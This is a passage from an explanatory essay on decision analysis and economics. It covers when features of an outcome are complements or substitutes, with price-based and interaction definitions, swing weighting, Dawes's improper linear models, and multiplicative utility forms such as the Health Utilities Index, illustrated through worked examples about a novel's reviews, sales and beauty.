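F′ has to be positive, but F″ can have either sign, and the second term can outweigh the first. For example, squaring all eight values for the novel keeps their ranking, but reviews and sales no longer interact, since 3² + 4² = 5². Cubing them makes reviews and sales complements, with an interaction of 125 − 27 − 64 = +34. Taking square roots makes reviews and beauty substitutes, because √11 ≈ 3.32 is less than √3 + √5 ≈ 3.97.

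Weinstein (2020) notes an exception in *Direct Complementarity*. The sign doesn't depend on the scale if one of the goods makes no difference at the starting point. Suppose that good reviews do nothing for a plain novel but improve a beautiful one. On any increasing scale, they add zero to the value of the plain novel and a positive amount to the value of the beautiful one, so reviews and beauty are complements.

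Observing more purchases doesn't solve the general problem. Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique showed in 2007 that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, then so does one in which the goods are complements in Edgeworth and Pareto's sense. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya describe this result in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications* and use a definition based on prices instead.

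### Definitions based on prices

Two goods are *gross complements* if raising the price of one reduces demand for the other while the buyer's income stays the same, and *gross substitutes* if it increases that demand. The *net* definition, from Hicks and Allen, removes the effect of the buyer becoming poorer. We imagine giving the buyer just enough extra money to stay as well off as before the price rise, then apply the same test.

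These definitions can conflict for the same person. Suppose a shopper with £40 values x units of rice and y units of beans at xy, and both cost £1 a unit. The shopper buys 20 of each, for a value of 400. If beans go up to £4, the shopper still buys 20 units of rice but only 5 of beans. The cheapest way to get back to a value of 400 would be to buy 40 units of rice and 10 of beans, which costs £80.

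| Test | Result | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction, with value xy | positive | complements |
| Interaction, with value log x + log y | zero | independent |
| Gross: demand for rice at the same income | stays at 20 | independent |
| Net: demand for rice with compensation | rises from 20 to 40 | substitutes |

The two interaction tests use different scales for the same ranking, a contrast that De Jaegher (2008), in *Asymmetric substitutability*, also draws.

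Gross complementarity can also run in only one direction. De Jaegher shows that, with two goods, this happens exactly when demand for one is sensitive to its own price and demand for the other is not. For example, someone might spend all their money on bread and theatre tickets. If tickets become more expensive, they buy so many fewer that they spend less on tickets overall, which leaves more for bread. If bread becomes more expensive, they buy almost as much as before, so they spend more on bread and have less left for tickets. Bread is then a gross substitute for tickets, but tickets are a gross complement to bread.

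The net definition is symmetric, but it doesn't allow two goods to be complements when they are the only two, because a shopper who has less of one needs more of the other to stay equally well off. Hicks and Allen therefore said that complementarity makes sense only with at least three goods. Even with three, a good can't be a net complement to both of the others, because the shopper has to give up something in exchange for more of it. Any two of the three possible pairs share a good, so at most one pair can be complements. Interactions have no such limit, so each of three features in a novel could make the other two more valuable.

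A third good can also affect the result of the price tests. Suppose that butter and jam are mild substitutes, but that both go well with bread. An extra unit of any of the three lowers its own marginal utility by £1. An extra unit of butter or jam lowers the marginal utility of the other by £0.10 and raises that of bread by £0.50. An extra unit of bread raises the marginal utility of both butter and jam by £0.50. If the price of butter rises by £0.54, the shopper buys 0.75 units less butter, 0.45 less bread and 0.15 less jam. Having less butter slightly raises the marginal utility of jam, but having less bread lowers it by more. Butter and jam are therefore complements by both price tests, even though they are substitutes by their interaction. Weinstein gives the general form of this example.

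Berry, Haile and colleagues reach a related result about competing products in *Complementarity Without Superadditivity*. A pair of products that is worth more together than separately can make competing pairs complements in the price sense, even though those pairs are not worth more together.

The net test even depends on how the other goods are described. In an example from Weinstein, an investor chooses among three assets, and the first two are substitutes. Replacing the third asset with a fund that mixes all three can make the first two complements, although the investor can still buy the same portfolios at the same prices. This happens because the test now holds the fund's price fixed, so if the first asset becomes more expensive, another asset in the fund must have become cheaper.

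### Samuelson's return to the older definition

The economist Paul Samuelson reviewed the dispute in 1974, forty years after Hicks and Allen's paper. According to Weinstein, he complained that the price definitions seem to be about complementarity only indirectly. One of his examples was coffee, tea and sugar. If someone takes two spoonfuls of sugar in coffee and one in tea, cheaper tea can reduce their demand for sugar, even though sugar goes with both drinks. Each cup they switch from coffee to tea uses one spoonful less.

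The older definition fits the ordinary idea better, but it compares steps that start at different levels of value, such as 5 to 11 and 0 to 3. It therefore needs a *cardinal* scale, one on which the sizes of differences mean something.

Samuelson's answer was to define complements relative to a particular scale. According to Chambers and colleagues, he suggested two. One measures an outcome by the least money that would buy something equally good at fixed prices. The other is the utility function that represents a person's choices between lotteries. Both scales give an interaction a definite sign, but the signs can differ because a person's attitude to risk affects only the lottery scale.

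The interaction definition is the right one for the novel because a writer can't buy beauty and good reviews separately at posted prices. *Stochastic Complementarity* (Manzini, Mariotti and Ülkü, 2014) makes this point about the characteristics of a single object, and asks whether beauty in a partner is a complement to wealth or a substitute for it. The paper also considers free goods, such as museums and online newspapers, whose prices never change.

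Another approach is to look at how often people choose the goods together, but this can give conflicting answers. Over five days, 13.7% of people in one dataset read both the print and online versions of the *Washington Post*, 44.7% read only print, 4.3% read only online and 37.3% read neither. About 23% of print readers also read online, compared with 18% of everyone, so the correlation suggests complements. But fewer people read both versions than read exactly one, which suggests substitutes if we treat the frequencies as values and add them. The correlation also doesn't establish that the versions are complements, because people who love news may read both even if each makes the other less useful.

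### Perfect substitutes have fixed marginal utility

A commenter on Ngo's post objected to his contrast between fixed marginal utility and substitutes, because *perfect* substitutes have fixed marginal utility. If the value of an outcome is x + 2y, another unit of x always adds 1 and another unit of y always adds 2.

The commenter is right about how economists use the term. Two goods are perfect substitutes if they trade off at a constant rate, and here two units of x can always replace one unit of y. Hicks and Allen drew curves through combinations of goods that a person likes equally. For perfect substitutes the curve is a straight line, and for goods useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, it has a right-angled corner.

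But x and y don't interact. Three units of x alone are worth 3, two units of y alone are worth 4, and together they are worth 7. Ngo's contrast therefore holds if "substitutes" means features that interact negatively, so that the marginal utility of each falls as the other increases. It fails if the word includes perfect substitutes, whose value function can be a linear sum.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same goods can be substitutes in both senses. If someone doesn't care whether a pencil is blue or black, the colours trade off one for one, so they are perfect substitutes. If every pencil is equally useful, the value of a collection is the number of blue pencils plus the number of black ones, and the colours don't interact. If each extra pencil is less useful than the last, the value might be the square root of that total. The colours still trade off one for one, but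 one pencil of either colour is worth 1 and one of each is worth only √2 ≈ 1.41, so the interaction is about −0.59.

### Where interactions come from

Features often interact because they contribute to the same end. If that end has diminishing returns, the features become substitutes, as in the first section, where reviews and sales both made the writer better known. A fixed limit has the same effect. Suppose good reviews provide 3 units of reassurance and high sales provide 4, and each unit is worth 1 up to a limit of 5. Together they are worth 5 rather than 7, so whichever feature comes second adds less than it would alone.

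A threshold that requires both features has the opposite effect. Suppose a prize jury considers only well-reviewed books and chooses only beautiful ones, and winning is worth 3 to the writer. Without the prize, good reviews are worth 3 and beauty is worth 5. A book with both also wins the prize, so it is worth 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. The interaction is +3 because a book needs both features to win.

A pair can also be complements over part of its range and substitutes over the rest. Suppose that reviews and sales each have three levels, and each step up adds one point to the writer's reputation. One point attracts little notice and is worth 1. Two points secure the next contract and are worth 4. Three points are worth 5, and a fourth adds nothing.

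| | Poor sales | Fair sales | High sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor reviews | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Fair reviews | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Good reviews | 4 | 5 | 5 |

For a writer with poor reviews and poor sales, raising both to fair is worth 4, while raising just one is worth 1. The interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = +2. For a writer with fair reviews and fair sales, raising either to the top level is worth 1, and raising both is also worth 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

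An analyst who asked about only the four corners of the table would get 5 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −3 and call the features substitutes. That number is the sum of the interactions in the table's four smaller squares, which are +2, −2, −2 and −1. It would mislead an unknown writer deciding whether to work on both features at once. An interaction test should therefore use the levels the writer is actually choosing between.

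### Larger bundles

Two terms extend the idea of substitutes and complements to bundles of any size. A value function is *submodular* if a feature never adds more to a bundle than it adds to a smaller bundle contained in it. In symbols, if A is part of B, and f is a feature outside B, then

v(A with f) − v(A) ≥ v(B with f) − v(B)

The function is *supermodular* if the inequality is always reversed. If both conditions hold, each feature always adds the same amount, so the function is additive. Neither condition holds for the writer with the eight values, because reviews add less when sales are high and more when the book is beautiful.

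If an empty bundle is worth 0, then under a submodular function a bundle is never worth more than the sum of its parts, and under a supermodular one it is never worth less. One can test for submodularity by checking that no pair of features has a positive interaction under any combination of the other features. With ten features, there are 45 pairs and 2⁸ = 256 combinations of the remaining eight, which makes 11,520 interactions to check. Checking each pair only with all other features absent covers just 45 of them.

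Those 45 can miss an interaction altogether. In *Bundling Complements* (Zhong, 2026), buyers value a bundle at a premium if it contains every item in a certain core. Suppose the core is reviews, sales and beauty, and the premium is 6, perhaps because only a novel with all three becomes a classic. Each pair is worth the sum of its parts, 7, 8 or 9, but a novel with all three features is worth 12 + 6 = 18. Each pair therefore has an interaction of +6, but only when the third feature is present.

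The sign of the interaction can reverse depending on what someone already has. Suppose one literary prize is worth 2 to a writer, any two of three prizes are worth 3, and all three are worth 5. If the writer has won nothing, any two prizes are substitutes, with an interaction of 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Once the writer has one prize, the other two become complements, because winning one adds 1 and winning both adds 3, which gives an interaction of 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. Comparing the value of all three prizes with the sum of their separate values would not reveal this change, since 5 is still less than 2 + 2 + 2.

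Even when no two goods are ever substitutes, the way the complementary pairs fit together can matter. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2025), in *Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, study when a market has prices at which every buyer gets what they want and nothing with a positive price goes unsold. They find that this depends on how bundles interact as well as on how single goods do. One of their examples, about apples, bananas and coconuts, is easy to illustrate with numbers.

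Suppose an apple, a banana and a coconut are for sale, and each of three buyers values a different pair at £1 and anything less than that pair at nothing. Only one buyer can get a pair. If it is the apple and the banana, these can cost at most £1 in total, and the coconut is left over, so its price must be zero. But the other two buyers each want the coconut with either the apple or the banana, so they would also want to buy unless the apple and the banana cost at least £1 each. No prices satisfy all these conditions.

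Now suppose the buyer who wanted the apple and the coconut wants all three fruits instead, and values the set at £1. Pricing the banana at £1 and the others at zero solves the problem, because the first buyer can take the apple and the banana and nobody else can gain by buying. Apples and coconuts are complements in both markets, but in the second, each makes the other more valuable only when the buyer also has a banana.

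## Building the sum and judging how wrong it can be

If the writer's preferences pass the independence tests, the writer can score one feature at a time. The procedure is to fix the worst and best level of each feature, draw a curve that scores the levels in between, give each feature a weight, and add up:

v = w₁v₁(reviews) + w₂v₂(sales) + w₃v₃(beauty)

Each curve runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, so a feature's weight is the value of moving it from worst to best. Without fixed end points, the terms of the sum would have no definite size. As *Factored Utility* points out, we could add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing any total.

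Suppose the novels have average ratings from 1 to 5 stars, sales from 1,000 to 50,000 copies and beauty scores from 0 to 10. Multiplying the familiar values by ten avoids fractions and gives weights of 30 for reviews, 40 for sales and 50 for beauty. The worst possible novel is then worth 0 and the best possible 120.

### Drawing a value curve

A common way to draw the curve is *midvalue splitting*. The analyst asks for the level midway in value between the two ends: "What number of copies is as big an improvement over 1,000 as 50,000 is over that number?"

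If the writer says 25,500, which is also halfway in number of copies, the curve may be a straight line. An S-shaped curve can also pass through that point, so the analyst asks the writer to split each half again. If the answers are 13,250 and 37,750, a straight line fits so far, and the marginal utility of sales seems to depend on neither the level of sales nor the other features.

Another writer might say 12,000, because the first few thousand readers matter most. Suppose this writer then splits the lower half at 5,000 copies and the upper half at 26,000.

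| Copies sold | Score on this curve | Points, with a weight of 40 | Points on a straight curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 12,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 26,000 | 0.75 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

As with the square roots in the first section, the bend doesn't stop the values from adding up.

These questions are about strength of preference. For a utility function, the analyst can ask about gambles instead: "What chance of selling 50,000 copies, with 1,000 copies otherwise, would be as good as selling 12,000 for certain?" Braziunas and Boutilier use the answer as the score for the middle level. If utility is additive, the question doesn't need to mention reviews or beauty. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, warns that many people lack the skill with probability that such questions require and find them confusing.

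The analyst can also distort the curve by accident. In midvalue splitting, the analyst often starts by suggesting a level and asking whether it is the midpoint. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested this with 320 people and found that the suggested level could change the curves and therefore the options' total values. The effect was smaller when the analyst suggested no level, or countered the first suggestion with another. So it is better to let the writer name the midpoint unprompted.

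### Setting the weights

The usual way to set weights is to compare *swings*, the moves from each feature's worst level to its best. The writer imagines a novel with one-star reviews, 1,000 sales and a beauty score of 0, and chooses which feature to raise to its best level first. That swing gets 100 points, and the writer rates the others against it. If the writer chooses beauty and judges the swings in sales and reviews to be 80% and 60% as valuable, those swings get 80 and 60 points. Halving all three scores gives the weights of 50, 40 and 30.

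Asking only how important each feature is isn't enough to set its weight, because the weight also depends on the range being considered. If an increase in sales from 1,000 to 50,000 copies is worth 40 points on a straight curve, an increase from 1,000 to 25,500 is worth 20. The writer cares about readers as much as before, but the difference in sales is smaller. On the bent curve in the table, the narrower range would be worth about 30. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting, which takes the range into account, the critical element of the method.

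*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight and fuel economy, performance and style 10% each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the cheapest gets 10 for price and the most expensive gets 0, the cheapest car wins with 7 points to the most expensive car's 3, although it is worst or joint worst on everything else. The $200 difference has received the weight the buyer meant for price in general. If the buyer had in mind a range of $8,000, the correct weight for price is about 18%, and the most expensive car wins easily.

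People find this adjustment hard. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments that varied the ranges and compared three ways of setting weights: rating importance directly, rating swings, and making trade-offs between features. Monat reports the results on an index that is 0 if people leave the weight unchanged and 1 if they adjust it fully. For the novel, we can read the index as the fraction of the necessary 20-point reduction that a writer would make after the sales range is halved, with the other weights fixed.

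| Method | Index | Sales weight after halving the range (correct answer: 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating importance | 0.12 | 37.6 |
| Rating swings | 0.62 | 27.6 |
| Making trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 24.4 to 27.4 |

A writer who rated importance would value the smaller swing in sales more than the whole swing in reviews, which is worth 30. The other two methods would also give sales too much weight, but they would rank the swings correctly.

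Like Fischer, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* that people adjusted too little with both methods they tested. Monat gives their average index as 0.34.

People who rate importance may be thinking of a range they know from experience rather than the one in front of them. Monat therefore asks the buyer to name a terrible price and an excellent one from experience, scores these 0 and 10, and applies ordinary importance weights. When 42 students and staff used this method on cars priced within $200 of each other, none ranked the cheapest above the middle one, compared with six when using swing weights.

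This evidence is weaker than it looks because Monat designed the test around a case where swing weights were likely to fail, and treated preferring the middle car as the right answer. But the middle car cost $100 more for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point of style, so someone could reasonably prefer the cheaper car. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights for stated ranges. Whichever range the analyst uses, the question should state it.

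A trade-off between two features can check their weights. Suppose that raising reviews from worst to best is exactly as good as raising beauty from 0 to 6, and that 6 scores 0.6 on the beauty curve. If beauty has a weight of 50, reviews must have a weight of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Ha and Haddawy use such questions to find the ratio between two weights. If the writer's swing ratings imply a different ratio, the writer needs to reconsider at least one answer.

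Changing the range should change the weight of the full swing, but not the value of a given step within it. In practice, it can change the value of a step too. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* describes a laboratory experiment in which people bought more after price increases that widened the range of prices. The estimates imply that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more. If people's values shift like this, weights from one set of options may not apply to another.

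### Adding up, and what it saves

With the weights and curves in place, the rest is arithmetic. Suppose one possible novel sells 26,000 copies and scores 0.5 for reviews and 0.2 for beauty. Another sells 5,000 copies and scores 0.8 and 0.7. Using the bent sales curve, the first is worth

30 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.2 = 55

and the second is worth

30 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.7 = 69

The writer can then see how much the result depends on a doubtful weight. Compared with the second novel, the first gains half the sales weight but loses 9 points on reviews and 25 on beauty, so it comes out ahead only if the sales weight is above 68. A writer who is unsure whether that weight should be 35 or 45 will rank the second novel higher either way.

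An additive value function takes far fewer judgements than one with no special form. Three features at five levels each make 5³ = 125 possible novels. If the worst is worth 0, a function with no special form needs 124 more numbers. An additive one needs 12, because each feature has four levels above its worst. Three of the 12 are the weights, and the other nine are the scores of the three middle levels on each curve. With ten features at five levels each, there are 9,765,625 possible outcomes, but an additive function needs only 40 numbers.

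### When rough weights are good enough

A weighted sum can predict well even if its weights are badly chosen. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions with weighted sums of the same information. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to predict as well as possible, and "improper" if they came from somewhere else, such as intuition or a random number generator.

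He drew on five studies. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic and which neurotic. In two others, 80 graduate students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 students. The fourth compared an admissions committee's ratings with the ratings staff later gave the students. In the fifth, people used the size, eccentricity and greyness of ellipses to estimate their values, which the experimenters had set by a formula.

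Dawes and Corrigan made 10,000 random models for each study. They fixed only the direction of each feature's effect, so that good exam results, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. They also standardised the features, rescaling them to have the same spread. Otherwise, adding an exam score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 would be meaningless, for the same reason that a weight is meaningless without a range. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

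| Target | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in every study. The best possible weights have an unfair advantage here because they are fitted to the same cases they predict. For the first four studies, Dawes also reports how well the fitted weights predicted new cases, and equal weights did better in three.

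Weights matter so little partly because different weighted sums of the same features tend to agree. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to about 0.93, but if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.5. Weights therefore matter more when the features are negatively correlated, as they are for a writer whose more beautiful books tend to sell worse.

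This success probably doesn't show that value is usually a sum, because a sum can also correlate strongly with a value that consists entirely of interactions. The value of the ellipses was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were the levels of the three features, so no feature added anything when the other two were at zero. A sum with equal weights still had a correlation of 0.97 with this value.

The same thing can happen with a novel. Suppose there are three possible features, each pair is worth 1, and no feature is worth anything alone. A novel with one feature is then worth 0, one with two is worth 1, and one with all three is worth 3. Across the eight possible novels, the number of features still has a correlation of 0.89 with value. Dawes explains that linear models work well when a higher level of each feature goes with a better result, whatever the levels of the others. This condition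 is much weaker than requiring each feature always to add the same amount.

A weight that predicts well may also be wrong as a measure of value. In the first section's example of correlated reviews and sales, a model that predicted value from reviews alone would give reviews a weight of 4.6 rather than 3. A weight of 4.6 is right for forecasting, but a writer deciding how much to give up for good reviews, with sales held fixed, should use 3.

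Dawes's judges were also predicting outcomes that could be checked, such as grades. A writer who says that beauty matters more in a well-reviewed book isn't making such a prediction. If a sum conflicts with the writer's considered preferences, the writer may have reason to reconsider, but the success of sums at predicting grades doesn't show that the writer is mistaken.

### The best sum for a novel that isn't one

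We can measure the error directly for the writer whose eight values include both complements and substitutes. This writer already has a value for every novel and doesn't need a sum, but fitting one shows how much it gets wrong. The *least-squares* fit is the sum that makes the total of the squared errors as small as possible:

v ≈ −0.25 + 3.5 × reviews + 3 × sales + 6.5 × beauty

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Since every combination appears once, a feature's coefficient is the average amount it adds. For example, good reviews add 3 to a plain novel with poor sales, 1 to a plain bestseller, 6 to a beautiful novel with poor sales and 4 to a beautiful bestseller, for an average of 3.5.

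| Features present | Value to the writer | Best-fitting sum | Value minus sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reviews | 3 | 3.25 | −0.25 |
| Sales | 4 | 2.75 | +1.25 |
| Beauty | 5 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| Reviews and sales | 5 | 6.25 | −1.25 |
| Reviews and beauty | 11 | 9.75 | +1.25 |
| Sales and beauty | 9 | 9.25 | −0.25 |
| All three | 13 | 12.75 | +0.25 |

The sum has a correlation of about 0.98 with the true values, and its largest error is 1.25. But it ranks reviews alone above sales alone, when the true order is the opposite. This happens because the sum uses the average gain from reviews, which includes the large gains they bring to beautiful novels and so overstates what they add to a plain one.

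No sum can have a maximum error below 1.25, as two pairs of novels show. The first pair is a novel with sales alone and a novel with reviews and beauty. The second is a novel with beauty alone and a novel with reviews and sales. Each pair contains each feature exactly once, so any sum must give both pairs the same total. But the writer's totals are 4 + 11 = 15 for the first pair and 5 + 5 = 10 for the second. The sizes of the errors on these four novels must therefore add up to at least 5, so at least one error must be 1.25 or more.

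Whether an error of 1.25 matters depends on how far apart the options are. If no score is wrong by more than 1.25, two novels whose scores differ by more than 2.5 must be in the right order, because at worst one score is 1.25 too high and the other 1.25 too low. A well-reviewed, beautiful novel scores 7 more than a plain bestseller, so the sum ranks those two correctly. But a novel with only good reviews and one with only good sales score just 0.5 apart. The sum puts them in the wrong order, and a writer who trusted it would lose 1 point of value.

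Adding the separate values of 3, 4 and 5 would get that comparison right, because those values are exact for novels with only one feature. But it would value a well-reviewed, beautiful novel at 8 instead of 11, and so rank it below a beautiful bestseller at 9. By choosing the bestseller, the writer would get an outcome worth 2 less.

The sum therefore needs to fit the novels the writer is actually choosing between. If all of them will be beautiful, the best fit is 5.5 + 5 × reviews + 3 × sales. If all of them will be plain, it is 0.5 + 2 × reviews + 3 × sales. Each sum ranks its four novels correctly and is never wrong by more than 0.5, but good reviews get a weight of 5 in the first and 2 in the second.

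## Scoring features that interact

A writer who gives good reviews a weight of 5 among beautiful novels and 2 among plain ones is no longer using a single sum. To compare all eight novels with one formula, the writer needs one that lets features interact. The simplest such formula requires just one more judgement than a sum, but it assumes that every pair of features interacts in the same direction. More flexible formulas drop this assumption, but they require more judgements and their terms are easier to misread.

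### One constant for every interaction

Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa set out the *multiplicative form* in a 1976 textbook. It relies on a condition called *utility independence*. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines a group of features as utility independent of the rest if someone's preferences between lotteries over that group don't depend on the levels at which the other features are fixed. This condition extends the idea of preferential independence to lotteries.

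To test whether sales are utility independent of beauty, we can ask the writer how many guaranteed sales would be as good as a coin flip between 1,000 and 50,000. If the answer is 12,000 for both a plain novel and a beautiful one, and the answers also match for other gambles on sales, then sales are utility independent of beauty, though they may still matter much more when the book is beautiful.

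Bacchus and Grove illustrate the difference with a person who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, health alone at 2, wealth alone at 1 and neither at 0. This person prefers a better chance of health, whether rich or poor, and a better chance of wealth, whether healthy or ill, so each feature is utility independent of the other. But an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, while a lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely is worth only 2. Both lotteries offer a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, so additive independence fails.

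For two features, we can derive the multiplicative form in a few lines. If two utility functions rank all lotteries over reviews in the same way, they can differ only in their zero and unit. So if reviews are utility independent of beauty, a change in beauty can only add a constant to the utilities of the review levels and multiply the differences between them by a positive number. Set the utility of the worst novel to 0. Let x be the utility of a given level of reviews when beauty is at its worst, and y the utility of a given level of beauty when reviews are at their worst. The two levels together then have the utility

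y + m(beauty) × x

where m is the multiplier. If beauty is also utility independent of reviews, the same argument gives

x + n(reviews) × y

These two expressions are equal, so (m − 1)/y = (n − 1)/x. The left side depends only on beauty and the right side only on reviews, so both must equal some constant K. Substituting 1 + Ky for m gives

u = x + y + Kxy

If K is positive, the features are complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes, and if it is 0, the utility function is a sum. Multiplying by K and adding 1 turns the equation into a product:

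1 + Ku = (1 + Kx)(1 + Ky)

With more features, the product has one bracket for each if the features are *mutually* utility independent, meaning that every group of features is utility independent of the rest. Bacchus and Grove note that one doesn't have to check every group, because certain sets of n conditions are enough for n features. Checking only that each single feature is utility independent of the rest isn't enough.

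The weights determine K. The best novel has a utility of 1, and each weight is the utility of a novel with that feature at its best and everything else at its worst. For two features with weights k₁ and k₂, K must satisfy k₁ + k₂ + Kk₁k₂ = 1.

| Weights | Sum of weights | K | Interaction, Kk₁k₂ | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4/0.09 ≈ 4.44 | +0.4 | complements |
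| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | independent |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1.4 | −0.4/0.49 ≈ −0.82 | −0.4 | substitutes |

In the top row, each feature alone is worth 0.3, so the remaining 0.4 comes from having both. In the bottom row, the separate values add up to 0.4 more than the value of having both. The two interactions are equally large but have very different values of K, so K shows the direction of an interaction but is a poor measure of its size.

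The multiplicative form needs only one more judgement than a sum. In a sum scaled to have a maximum of 1, the last weight follows from the others, whereas in the multiplicative form the writer has to judge every weight, and K follows from them.

The price is that a single K has to serve every pair. Multiplying out the brackets for three features gives

u = x + y + z + K(xy + xz + yz) + K²xyz

For the writer with the eight values, the interaction of reviews and sales is −2, so K × 3 × 4 would have to be −2, which makes K equal to −1/6. Reviews and beauty have an interaction of +3, so K would have to be 1/5. Sales and beauty don't interact, so K would have to be 0. No single K fits all three pairs, because the weights are positive and any K would therefore give all three interactions the same sign as itself.

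The multiplicative form also can't produce a ranking that no sum fits, such as this writer's, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that gives the same ranking.

### How a health index came to use a product

Health economists have used the multiplicative form for decades. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, developed in Canada, describes a person's health by vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. Each has five or six levels, which makes 972,000 possible states of health. On the index's scale, perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0. The SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025) gives the Canadian formula:

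u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 if the person has no problem with that feature and decreases as the problem gets worse. The worst possible state scores −0.36, which means the Canadians surveyed considered it worse than being dead. Statistics Canada still includes the index in alternate cycles of its national health survey, according to *Mapping the Washington Group on Disability Statistics disability measure to the Health* (Charters, Kohen and Bernier, 2025).

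To test whether an outcome's value is the sum of its features, researchers ask people to value *corner states*, in which one feature is at its worst level and all the others are at their best. Each feature's weight is the loss in its corner state divided by the loss when every feature is at its worst. If the weights sum to 1, the losses add up. *Development of the Incontinence Utility Index* explains this for a measure of urinary problems.

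In the Japanese version of the index, the eight weights are each between 0.46 and 0.63 and sum to 4.50. For *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020), Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues interviewed 1,043 people and used the answers of 774 of them to fit the formula. If losses added up, a person with all eight problems at their worst would be 4.5 times as badly off as the participants thought.

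The constant in the formula for losses came out at −0.998. Because it is negative, losses overlap, and a second severe problem takes away less than it would from a healthy person. It follows that curing one problem is worth more to someone who doesn't have the other, so good levels of two features are complements. (A negative constant would mean substitutes if the formula measured gains.)

In the Japanese formula, u is 1.003 times the product of the factors, minus 0.003. The factor is 0.42 for the worst level of vision and 0.47 for the worst level of pain.

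| State of health | Utility by the formula | Utility if losses added up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 |
| Worst vision only | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Worst pain only | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.20 | −0.11 |

With a sum, the person with both problems would be worse off than dead. With the product, restoring perfect vision adds 0.58 to the score of someone otherwise healthy but only 0.27 to the score of someone in severe pain. Health economists multiply scores like these by years of life to compare treatments, so the choice between a sum and a product can affect which treatments look worth funding.

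Feeny, Krahn and colleagues (2016), in *Valuing Health Outcomes*, report that studies fitting the index in several countries all rejected the sum in favour of the product and found the features to be complements. Feeny helped develop the index, but the developers of a separate measure, the Assessment of Quality of Life, reached the same conclusion.

The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, also provides indirect evidence. Researchers usually score it with a sum, but they have repeatedly found that the sum fits much better with extra terms. The British version, for example, adds one term if there is any problem and another if any feature is at its worst level. These terms make the effect of one problem depend on whether the person has others, so the "sum" already contains interactions. Another team fitted the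 multiplicative form to the same questionnaire and also rejected the sum. The improvement can be small, though. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* found that multiplicative models predicted people's valuations only slightly better than additive ones.

Researchers have also checked whether the index's formula predicts valuations that they didn't use to fit it. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) compared its predictions with direct valuations of 73 health states by a separate group in Hamilton, Ontario. The agreement was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. In the Japanese study it was 0.74 for 53 states. These figures don't show that the product is better than a sum, because a sum can predict values that depend on interactions, as it did with Dawes's ellipses. The corner states are better evidence for comparing the two.

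Choosing the product over the sum doesn't show that every pair of health features is complementary, because the product formula makes the pairs either all complements or all substitutes. A formula that let some pairs be complements and others substitutes might fit better, but Feeny and colleagues say it would be considerably harder to estimate.

The formula also describes a population's average preferences, from which individuals can differ a lot. In one study, patients waiting for or having a hip replacement valued their own health using gambles. Their average score was 0.65, while the index gave 0.55, and the two scores generally agreed poorly for individual patients.

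### Averages that penalise imbalance

A different approach is to average the feature scores in a way that gives extra importance to the lowest. The *power mean* raises each score to a power p, takes the average, and then takes the pth root:

M = [(xᵖ + yᵖ + zᵖ)/3]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean of the three scores. As p falls, a high score on one feature makes up less for a low score on another. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, the cube root of xyz. As p approaches negative infinity, M approaches the lowest score.

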